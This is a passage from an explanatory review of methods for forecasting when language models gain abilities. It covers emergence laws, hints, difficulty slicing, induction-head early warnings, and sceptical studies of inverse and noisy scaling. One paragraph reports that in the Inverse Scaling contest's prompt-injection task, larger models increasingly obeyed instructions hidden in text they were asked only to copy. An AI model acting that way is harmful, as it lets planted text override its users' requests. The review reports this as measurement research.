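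They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or bring out an ability the model already has. Their experiments on MMLU suggest that the threshold moves only if the model's parameters change. Removing the examples from the prompt, or training a short prefix to place in front of it, had little effect, but a very restricted update to the parameters moved the threshold about as far as full fine-tuning did.

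### Later work on fine-tuning and thresholds

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applied an emergence law to SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted law accounted for 95% of the variation in scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-14B. This extends the approach to a much harder task, but a close fit to fine-tuned models is weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model without fine-tuning.

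Developers increasingly use knowledge of the tests when they choose training data. This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that it distorts comparisons between models. The paper also reports that apparent emergence gradually disappeared as models trained more on the task, which agrees with the shift that Snell and colleagues found. This raises a question about what the few-shot threshold measures, since an ability may appear earlier than the law predicts if a developer adds task-like text to pretraining. For a dangerous ability, the threshold after fine-tuning may matter more anyway, because a person with access to the model could fine-tune it.

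### Giving the model part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat fine-tuning data as one of several kinds of help. Their own methods make the test easier without changing the model's parameters. Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and masking puts in the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In both cases, the researchers removed the final answer so that the model could not simply copy it. The third method, help from a stronger model, produced the GSM8K forecast that was within 3 points.

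Their joint curve for compute C and the amount of help H is

Score = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁ · log C + β₂ · H + β₃))

Here σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, F is the floor, B and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, and the β values are constants. The formula adds help and log compute inside the S-curve, so one unit of help has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). Setting help, H, to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test. With half the words of the GSM8K solutions visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%, whereas models without help stay at the floor until 10^22 FLOP.

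The researchers also tested the method on families of finished models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemma), using competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Across all families and tests, the method's median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an S-curve fitted to unaided scores. In the most extreme case, the unaided scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models provided so little information that the S-curve forecast almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts was off by 3 points.

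Averaging helped because the two methods' errors partly cancelled. On Delphi, when the reach was more than 10, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. Very weak models cannot make much use of a partial solution. Below 10^22 FLOP, none scored above 12% with truncation, even when the prompt contained everything except the answer. The stronger model's influence avoids this problem, but with Qwen2.5 it sometimes led small models to score higher than large ones at the same level of help. The small models' predictions were less confident, so the stronger model overrode them more often.

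Random variation between training runs also affects these forecasts. With help from the stronger model, the average error over nine Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most model sizes, and 10.2 points when they used only one run per size.

On its own, a two-step forecast through the loss on GSM8K's written solutions missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The small models' accuracies were all near zero, so the step from loss to accuracy gave an almost flat line.

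Hints require someone to write or generate a correct solution to every problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect this to become harder as tests approach the limits of what models can do. For an ability that neither people nor machines have yet demonstrated, there would be no solution to reveal. The main results also leave out combinations of model family and test in which every model scored zero, so they are weak evidence of how often the method would forecast a rise that never comes.

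A related method helps developers choose which model to train further as a coding agent. Many base models, which have had no such training, cannot issue a valid command to a software tool, so an ordinary test tells them apart poorly. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) instead tested base models using records of successful agents' work. Across ten pairs of base and finished models, their three measures ranked the base models in nearly the same order as the finished models' scores on a version of SWE-bench. The ranking does not predict how much compute a model would need to succeed.

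### Scoring easy and hard questions separately

A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty and compared 56 models on six tasks where emergence had been reported, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. On hard questions, performance first fell with scale and then rose, in a U shape. On easy questions, it rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The two patterns offset each other at first, and the overall score rose sharply when performance on easy questions began to rise again.

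An invented four-option test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions shows the effect:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Second | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Largest | 50% | 24% | 37% |

The first three models look identical overall, but their answers differ considerably. A score below 25% on hard questions is worse than random guessing, which can happen when a model has learned enough to pick a plausible wrong option but not enough to rule it out.

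In their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, Wu and Lo use a continuous measure of performance and only models below the threshold. They fit one polynomial to performance on the easy questions and another to performance on the hard ones. They then extend both curves, combine them into a forecast of overall performance, and convert that forecast into accuracy.

Forecasting from the easy questions is difficult because their scores have to change direction again just where the forecast matters. In the invented example, a quadratic curve through the first three easy scores would forecast 14% for the largest model instead of 50%. A higher-degree polynomial can turn upwards again, but the data below the threshold may do little to determine where. Wu and Lo's forecasts were sensitive to the degree they chose. They judged the forecasts mainly from charts and did not publish a table of errors,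 so the forecasts' accuracy is hard to compare with the emergence law's.

Wu and Lo also set the thresholds by hand. Berti and colleagues object that the method relies on existing results to decide both where the threshold lies and which questions are hard. A forecaster whose models are all below the threshold would not know which models to leave out, or whether a threshold was coming. Wu and Lo's explanation of the flat stretch is better supported than their forecasts, because they did not find the same cancelling pattern on tasks whose scores improve from the start.

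The U shape may have another cause, at least in small models. In counting experiments by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. But among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout, so the U shape came from a change in the share of runs that succeeded. A forecaster with only one model of each size could not distinguish a real decline in the skill from a few unlucky runs.

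### Circuits that form before an ability

A model's internal structure can change before its answers do. The best-studied case involves induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text mentions Anna Kowalski and later repeats "Anna", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kowalski" next. Induction heads are a type of attention head, the component of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences a prediction. They rely on previous-token heads in an earlier layer, which link each token to the one before it.

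*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used the previous-token head as an early warning that a model would learn to predict repeated text. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe counted the ability as present once a model predicted repeated text at least 2 nats better, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

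The rule raised an alarm when a score for the previous-token head reached 0.10. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of training, and the alarms came in almost the same order in which the ability appeared (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so it detected the change as it happened.

Howe used half the seeds to set a forecast window 300 steps wide and the other half to test it. Howe then ran tests with new settings, publishing each rule before training the models.

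| Test | Runs in which the ability appeared within the forecast window |
|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, proportional window | 5 of 5 |

The last test used a different rule because the fixed lead of 975 steps no longer held. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per training step) made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times as long. The ratio of the alarm time to the time when the ability appeared was more stable. Over 80 runs, its median was 84%, so multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 gave a good estimate of when the ability would appear. Howe does not know why the ratio is so stable.

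An early-warning rule must also give no warning when no ability is coming. Howe trained some models on text without repetition and others with only one layer, which is too few for an induction head, and the rule gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads are useful for another reason, and again prevented the models from learning induction. This time the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs. It had worked in the simpler languages partly because the previous-token head had no other use there. A combined rule, which Howe had specified before the test, also required the model's predictions of repeated text to have started improving. It gave no false alarms, and its median lead was longer, at 1,900 steps.

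Public models show the same sequence at a larger scale, but their checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing. In an OLMo-2 model from the Allen Institute for AI, the previous-token head had formed after 1 billion training tokens, but the ability was still missing. The ability was present at the next public checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens. In all five sets of Pythia models that Howe tested, the ability appeared between training steps 512 and 1,000, with no checkpoints in between.

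In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) had already related this timing to the training settings. They varied the batch size, the context length (how many tokens the model processes at once), and how often pairs of tokens repeat. Induction heads never formed at context lengths of 16 tokens or fewer. Such a relation gives the same forecast for every seed, whereas Howe's rule can give different forecasts for different seeds once training is under way.

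Evidence from other abilities suggests that attention patterns help produce an ability as well as signal it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each. On tasks such as repeating a sequence or working out which person in a sentence receives something, the ability appeared suddenly and at different times in different runs, and some small models never acquired it. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a checkpoint just after the rise into the one just before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. This supports the idea that the earlier model lacked those patterns. Copying them cannot be used for forecasting, because they come from a model that can already do the task.

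In larger models, part of the relevant circuit may be visible very early in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examined three models with about a billion parameters and could identify two-thirds of the heads in the final circuit after 0.3% to 2% of training. However, knowing which heads will matter is not enough to predict when the ability will appear.

Howe's method forecasts when an ability will appear in one training run, not how large a model must be to acquire it. By the time the method signals that an ability is coming, the developer has typically used about 84% of the compute needed for it to appear. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably on average, so timing and model size are related, but nobody has yet used a precursor in small models to make a forecast for a larger one.

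The method also needs a known precursor, which most abilities of concern lack. In separate experiments on small networks, Howe tried a probe that required no knowledge of the mechanism. It seemed to signal the ability 34,200 steps in advance, but it failed a follow-up test. The probe had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training process rather than the approaching ability.

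## The view that these forecasts are unreliable

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the predictable fall in a model's loss with its surprising gains in particular abilities, comparing the first to seasonal averages and the second to daily weather. Later sceptics have tried to measure how common such surprises are. They accept that some task scores follow smooth curves, but argue that a forecaster cannot know beforehand which ones will. Small changes in the data, the test or the random seed can also change whether a task's scores follow a smooth curve.

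### How often scores follow a smooth trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed results that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. Gadre's group had trained models of several sizes on different text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, the task score y depends on the validation loss x (the loss on text kept out of training) like this:

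y = a · e^(c·x) + b

A plot of y against e^(c·x) is then a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to larger models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted such a line closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five groups.

| Kind of irregular trend | What happens to the score as models improve |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
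| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises in an S-curve |

The 39% describes only one family of curves, so the other tasks may still be predictable by other methods. Breakthrough tasks count as failures here, although an S-curve can describe them, and Krajewski and colleagues forecast such curves fairly closely once models scored clearly above chance. But an S-curve does not help predict a score that falls, fluctuates or changes direction. The 39% may also overstate how well a straight line predicts performance, because fitting known results is easier than predicting those of larger models.

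### Conclusions that change with the setup

Researchers who compare models trained on different texts have to measure their losses on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation text could reverse the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, and measured loss on either C4 or code in 100 programming languages.

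| Test | Better training text, with loss measured on C4 | Better training text, with loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | RedPajama | C4 |

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little. A model trained on C4 would have to become much better at English to reach the same loss on code as a model trained on RedPajama, so at equal code loss it does better on an English test. A loss threshold, such as the 2.2 nats that Du and colleagues found, therefore applies only to a particular combination of training and validation text.

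The way researchers run a test can also affect the trend they find. Lourie and colleagues compared results from Gadre's group and the DataDecide project on the ten tasks the two had in common, using the loss on C4 for both. They highlight three tasks with different trends. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in DataDecide's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a trend in Gadre's results and none in DataDecide's. MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise differed. The two projects used different model designs, prompts and numbers of worked examples, and sometimes different numbers of answer options.

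Some of these problems have simple fixes. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, so adding weaker or stronger models should help. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may eventually make such forecasts routine. Until then, they advise researchers to check that a trend exists in their own setup before relying on it. Researchers cannot check this for an emergent ability until some model has begun to succeed.

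*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, traced part of the unreliability to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers fitted a loss law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using the best of the randomly chosen settings at each size, and tested it on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

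Long extrapolations remained unreliable even with careful tuning. When the researchers fitted the law repeatedly to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because each gave a different estimate of the loss that no amount of scale can remove. In a comparison of two transformer designs, the fitted laws predicted that the older design would eventually overtake the newer one if each had its own minimum loss, but not if both had the same minimum.

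This follow-up only partly answers the 2025 paper, because it concerns loss. It concludes that small experiments can help developers improve a model if they keep their training data fixed, but still have limited power to predict large models' abilities when the data change.

### Identical runs that end differently

Two training runs with the same data, settings and model size can still differ in their random seed, which determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training examples. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so they cannot measure how much the seed affects the results.

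Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size will usually get the most common score and so see a jump.

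An average score can hide the difference between runs that learn a task and runs that do not. Suppose a run scores 90% if it learns the task and 2% if it does not, and larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Second | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| Third | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

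A forecast of 55% for the third model would match the average across runs but be wrong for every individual run. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 34% chance of seeing a single jump between the second and third models, a 23% chance of seeing it between the third and the largest, and a 15% chance between the first two. About a quarter of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded.

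With many runs at each model size, a forecaster could instead predict the odds that a run succeeds. In the example, these odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7 between the first two sizes, a factor of 3.9. If they kept rising by that factor, 62% of runs would succeed at the third size and 86% at the largest, close to the true 60% and 90%. Real odds may rise less evenly, and only small models are cheap enough to train dozens of times. The forecast would also give the developer of a large model a probability of success rather than a predicted score.

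Training small models with many random seeds helps only if a few of the runs succeed. In the addition experiment, none of the smallest networks succeeded. Successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. These networks were still well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Training with many seeds can therefore reveal an ability at a smaller size than training with one seed can, but only above some minimum size.

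All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the split, because Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they scored each answer on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. They also found two groups when they trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simple but wrong shortcut. Most of the six-layer networks learned the rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguished the two, but some learned the shortcut and scored 0%.

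The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Pretraining one many times was impractical for Zhao and colleagues, so they took a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained it further on news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, one group of models scored near zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around that level or above. The split therefore came mainly from whether the models had learned the answer format, and the experiment randomised only a small part of the model.

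Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models for which full pretraining runs are available. Some of the small models never learned to repeat a sequence, but all ten runs learned to at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. For that ability, the final outcome no longer depended on luck once models were large enough. Luck matters most near the threshold, where a forecast of emergence has to be accurate.

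### Trends that change direction

Larger models do worse on some tasks. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. People found many of the winning tasks easy.

One winning task was hindsight neglect, in which a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, a man takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and wins. The bet was still a bad one, since it loses almost $47 on average. Small models scored near chance, but models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or more did worse than chance, apparently because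 they had learned to judge a bet by its result.

Accuracy on this task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but reached 100% with GPT-4. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, which is why OpenAI gave the task as its example of an ability that was hard to predict. McKenzie and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may not belong in the same series as the earlier models, so the change may not be due to scale alone.

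Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all 11 tasks on the PaLM family, whose largest model used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. On six tasks, scores fell and then rose again as the models grew. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout.

Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks on which accuracy falls and then rises with model size contain an easier "distractor task". Asked what a beagle is not, a medium-sized model may associate "beagle" with "dog" but miss the "not", and so choose "dog". A smaller model guesses, and a larger one may account for the negation. They did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, a forecaster would need to know when models will learn to ignore the distraction, and the ability to ignore it is itself emergent.

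An upturn also doesn't mean that larger models have solved the task. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. One of these was Memo Trap, which asks for a famous saying with a different last word. GPT-4 did worse on it than every GPT-3 model.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's prompt-injection task, a model has to copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP, then got worse as they became more likely to follow the instruction. A safety team with only the smaller models would have forecast steady improvement.

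The direction of scaling can also depend on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example, none of the four remaining tasks still showed inverse scaling on PaLM. Three of the scaling curves became U-shaped and one became flat.

A rising total score on an ordinary benchmark can hide problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems, including 3.9% of those from MMLU's science and mathematics subjects and 11.3% of those from BoolQ. Wu and Lo's U-shaped trends on hard questions also show that a single test can contain opposing trends.

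### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Forecasts that use loss to predict task performance assume that two models with the same loss will perform equally well. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found exceptions in small models that fill in hidden words. They trained the models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and compared models that had almost reached it.

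A forecaster who looked only at the loss would miss some differences in task performance. Three changes affected task performance but left the loss nearly the same. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling improved performance, and so did using a larger model. Adding a training objective designed to harm performance made it worse. Among models with equal loss, those in a "flatter" region, where small changes to the parameters raised the loss less, performed better.

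The effect was clearest near the minimum loss, which Liu and colleagues say would take too much compute to reach with real text. Du and colleagues found that, further from that minimum, models of different sizes with equal loss had about equal scores. Lourie and colleagues found in their follow-up that both transformer designs had similar scores at equal loss when trained on the same data. They warn that this relationship does not hold when the data changes, and developers often change the data between model generations.

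Across finished models from different developers, the link between loss and test scores is weak. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* compares 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult tests. The models' loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores. A combination of measures based on how well each model predicted the text of worked solutions reached 0.81 on tests that the researchers had not used to choose the combination. In a separate experiment, such measures roughly halved the error of forecasts over an 18-fold increase in compute. Loss on general text may therefore be a poor guide to test scores. A better guide is available, but it requires worked solutions.

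### More reliable forecasts and what they leave out

One reply to the sceptics is to forecast average performance across tasks. Gadre's group did this and found that the average was predictable but scores on most individual tasks were irregular, which supports both sides. But an average can hide an emergent ability, since a jump from 0% to 80% on one of 46 tasks raises the average by only 1.7 points.

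Another way to make forecasts more reliable is to choose better benchmarks. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues (2025) compare how far a benchmark separates good models from bad ones (the signal) with how much a single model's score fluctuates between the last checkpoints of its training (the noise). Small experiments led to more reliable decisions on benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and forecasting errors were smaller on benchmarks with less noise. They also recommend averaging scores over several checkpoints and dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. But a test has no signal if every available model scores at chance, so a forecaster who selected strictly by this ratio would discard the tests on which an ability has yet to emerge.

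*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu et al., 2025) groups a benchmark's questions by how small models' success rates change with scale, and sets aside groups without a clear trend. It extrapolates the remaining groups and converts the result into a forecast for the full benchmark. This forecast can be accurate if performance on the predictable questions keeps the same relation to performance on the rest. The method gives no separate forecast for questions that small models never answer correctly, and a sudden improvement on those would break the relation.

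OpenAI had made a similar trade-off when it left the hardest programming problems out of its GPT-4 forecast. It had also noticed that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale, which is a good reason to forecast performance on groups of problems.

Lourie, Hu and Cho helped develop a different remedy, the NeuNeu network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. It can predict scores that level off or decline, but only after the new training run has started.

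## How far below a threshold can data still locate it?

Most other methods start from models smaller than the one in question, and their supporters disagree first about how much smaller those models can be. Those who prefer finer metrics expect to measure progress far below the threshold, while most who fit S-curves or broken curves need some models whose scores have begun to rise.

### Two thresholds behind one flat score

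Suppose a score follows an S-curve in the logarithm of training compute C:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(log₁₀ C − m)))

Here s is the share of the range from chance to a perfect score, 10^m is the midpoint, and 3 is the steepness. The largest available model used 10^23 FLOP. If the midpoint is at 10^25 FLOP, s for this model is 1/(1 + e^6), or 0.25%. If the midpoint is at 10^26 FLOP, s is 1/(1 + e^9), or 0.01%. Both results look like zero on an ordinary test, although the second ability needs ten times as much compute.

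The number of questions needed to tell the two midpoints apart depends on whether a model can get answers right by guessing. If models write their own answers and guessing scores nothing, about 2,000 questions are enough to keep the chance of mistaking either midpoint for the other to at most 5%. The model would average about five correct answers with the nearer midpoint and 0.25 with the farther one, so two or more correct answers favour the nearer one.

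On a test with four options per question, the same gains are only 0.19 and 0.01 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference to detect is 0.00176, and the standard deviation of a single answer is about 0.434. The forecaster therefore needs (2 × 1.645 × 0.434 / 0.00176)², or about 660,000, questions, while MATH, a large set of competition problems, has 12,500.

Even written answers can be right by luck. Snell and colleagues note that always giving the most common answer in GSM8K's training set would score 2.6% on the test, ten times the signal in this example. For the same reason, Hu and colleagues removed films with common words as titles, such as "It", from their emoji test. A very low success rate shows progress towards an ability only if the forecaster can rule out such shortcuts.

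### Why the shape of the curve matters

S-curves have misled forecasters of oil production and epidemics. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why with a growth equation:

y′ = k · H(y) · y

The quantity y grows at a rate k at first, and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling. Early on, H is close to 1, so early data can be used to estimate k but contain almost no information about when growth will slow. In one family of curves, H stays at exactly 1 until y is halfway to the ceiling. Curves with ceilings of 0.5 and 5 are then identical at first, so even infinitely many noiseless early measurements could not distinguish them. A forecaster can still get an answer by assuming a standard curve, but Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

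Forecasters of task scores at least know roughly where the ceiling is. They may also be able to estimate the steepness from similar tasks that models have already learned, which is the kind of outside knowledge Sandberg and colleagues recommend. But a small error in steepness can greatly change the estimated midpoint. A score of exactly 0.25% at 10^23 FLOP implies a midpoint of 10^26 FLOP if the steepness is 2, 10^25 if it is 3, and 10^24 if it is 6.

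A precise measurement of a second, smaller model would help. At 10^22 FLOP, the curve with a steepness of 3 predicts a score of 0.012%, and the curve with a steepness of 2 predicts 0.034%. Telling these apart takes about 55,000 attempts, which is feasible with repeated sampling. This is the best case for methods such as PassUntil, because they can extract a midpoint from scores that an ordinary test would record as zero.

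It works only if the curve really is a logistic S-curve. The direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, −log Q = A/C^α, can pass through the same two points exactly, with α = 0.176:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Logistic curve | Direct law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.0006% | 0.0001% |
| 10^22 | 0.012% | 0.012% |
| 10^23 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10^24 | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| 10^25 | 50% | 6.9% |

The direct law does not reach 50% until about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 2,000 times as much compute as the logistic curve. More attempts at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would not show which is right. The curves also differ at 10^21 FLOP, but both give success rates there below one in 100,000, the lowest rate PassUntil could detect. Running a model at 10^24 FLOP would show which is right, but it would take ten times as much compute as the largest run so far.

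Experiments with repeated sampling have also had limited reach. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested Pythia checkpoints on 128 GSM8K problems. They measured pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted −log(pass-at-k) = E + A/C^α, where C is pretraining compute. They used the fit to predict the performance of the 12-billion-parameter model, which was trained with 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP.

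For one attempt or 100, the forecast became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then settled at about 10% of −log(pass-at-k), so a true rate of 1% would be forecast as between 0.6% and 1.6%. Allowing 10,000 attempts raised the scores but did not allow reliable forecasts from smaller checkpoints. The fit then needed checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

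The four-digit addition experiment supports the same conclusion, since even noiseless data had to extend to the break before a fit could predict the rest of the curve. This strengthens the case for measuring something other than the flat score. Caballero and colleagues argue from information theory that knowing more relevant quantities cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about a result. But this assumes that the forecaster knows how those quantities relate to the result. When the forecaster has to infer that relation from a few training runs, each added quantity also adds constants to estimate.

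### How errors in loss grow into errors in compute

Methods that forecast a threshold in loss still have to convert it into compute. If reducible loss R falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), the compute needed for two different losses is related by

C₂ / C₁ = (R₁ / R₂)^(1/0.154) = (R₁ / R₂)^6.5

The exponent comes from the 2022 loss law. With the best division between parameters and data, it is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Chinchilla's reducible loss under that law was 0.247 nats. Suppose an ability really appears at that point, but the forecaster's threshold is wrong by 0.1 nats in either direction:

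| Error in the threshold loss | Reducible loss used | Effect on the compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats too low | 0.147 | (0.247 / 0.147)^6.5, or 29 times too high |
| 0.1 nats too high | 0.347 | (0.347 / 0.247)^6.5, or 9 times too low |

The errors are unequal because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. To estimate the compute within a factor of two, the forecaster must know the threshold to within about 0.025 nats, a stricter tolerance than the 0.1 nats Snell and colleagues allowed. Their forecasts for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA would still have met it, but those for MMLU and CoLA would not. At this point on the 2022 curve, an error as large as the one for MMLU would make the compute estimate 2.7 times too low, and one as large as CoLA's would make it 7 times too high.

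The estimate also depends on the loss that no amount of scale can remove. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate this floor at 1.82 nats rather than 1.69, which leaves Chinchilla with a reducible loss of about 0.156 nats. With their constants, setting the threshold 0.1 nats too low makes the compute estimate about 300 times too high, while setting it 0.1 nats too high makes the estimate too low by a factor of 16. Forecasts in nats therefore become less useful as the threshold approaches the floor.

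*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that errors in the exponent widen a forecast's uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the gap between the fitted runs and the target. If the exponent were 0.144 instead of 0.154, and both curves agreed at the largest fitted run, a loss forecast to need 10 times that run's compute would need 17% more than forecast, and one forecast to need 1,000 times would need 60% more. These figures assume that the power law holds and that the loss floor is known.

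A threshold measured on one dataset cannot simply be used in a loss law fitted on another, because the mismatch can be larger than any of these errors. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln 32,000 = 10.37 nats with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 10.82 nats with a 50,257-token vocabulary, a difference of 0.45 nats due to vocabulary size alone. Even on the same held-out text, the losses of models with different tokenizers are comparable only in a common unit, such as bits per character.

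### How far forecasts have reached

The table compares the main forecasts by reach. The errors are in different units, so they do not rank the methods.

| Forecast | Were fitted models above chance? | Reach | Error | In advance or back-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 on code | Yes | At least 1,000 | Small, but no figure published | In advance, registered |
| Schaeffer and colleagues: GSM8K pass rates | Yes, with repeated attempts | About 100 | About 10% of −log(pass rate) | Back-test |
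| Ruan and colleagues: four tasks once called emergent | Yes | 75 | Close fit, using the large models' other scores | Back-test, then a check on newer models |
| Krajewski and colleagues: twelve benchmarks | Yes | 6.7 | 2.0 points | Back-test |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*: rest of a training run | Yes, on many tasks | Up to 5 | 2.0 points | Back-test |
| Hu and colleagues: PassUntil | Yes, with repeated attempts | 2.6 | 0.05% to 21% of the score | Described as in advance, not registered |
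| van Adrichem and colleagues: GSM8K with hints | Only with help | 1,000 | 3 points | Back-test |
| Snell and colleagues: four tests | No, or barely | 1.9 to 4.3 | Under 0.1 nats | Back-test |
| Snell and colleagues: APPS | No, or barely | 4.6 | Unknown | In advance, unchecked |
| Howe: predicting repeated text | No | About 1.2, within a run | 24 of 25 runs in the forecast window | In advance, registered |

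Most forecasts that extrapolate task scores across a large increase in compute start from models that can already do the task to some extent, as OpenAI's coding forecast did. OpenAI extrapolated furthest for loss, accurately predicting GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

The GSM8K forecast of van Adrichem and colleagues is the exception, since it predicted far beyond its data using models that score at the floor without help. It is the strongest evidence that a forecaster can locate a threshold from far below. But it is a back-test on one series of models, and it relied on worked solutions and a stronger model that could use them.

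Snell and colleagues came closest to the original problem, forecasting an ordinary score from models that had not yet learned the task. But three of the GSM8K checkpoints turned out to be just past the fitted threshold. They scored below 3%, and nobody would have known they were past it without the larger models. The forecast still succeeded when those three were excluded.

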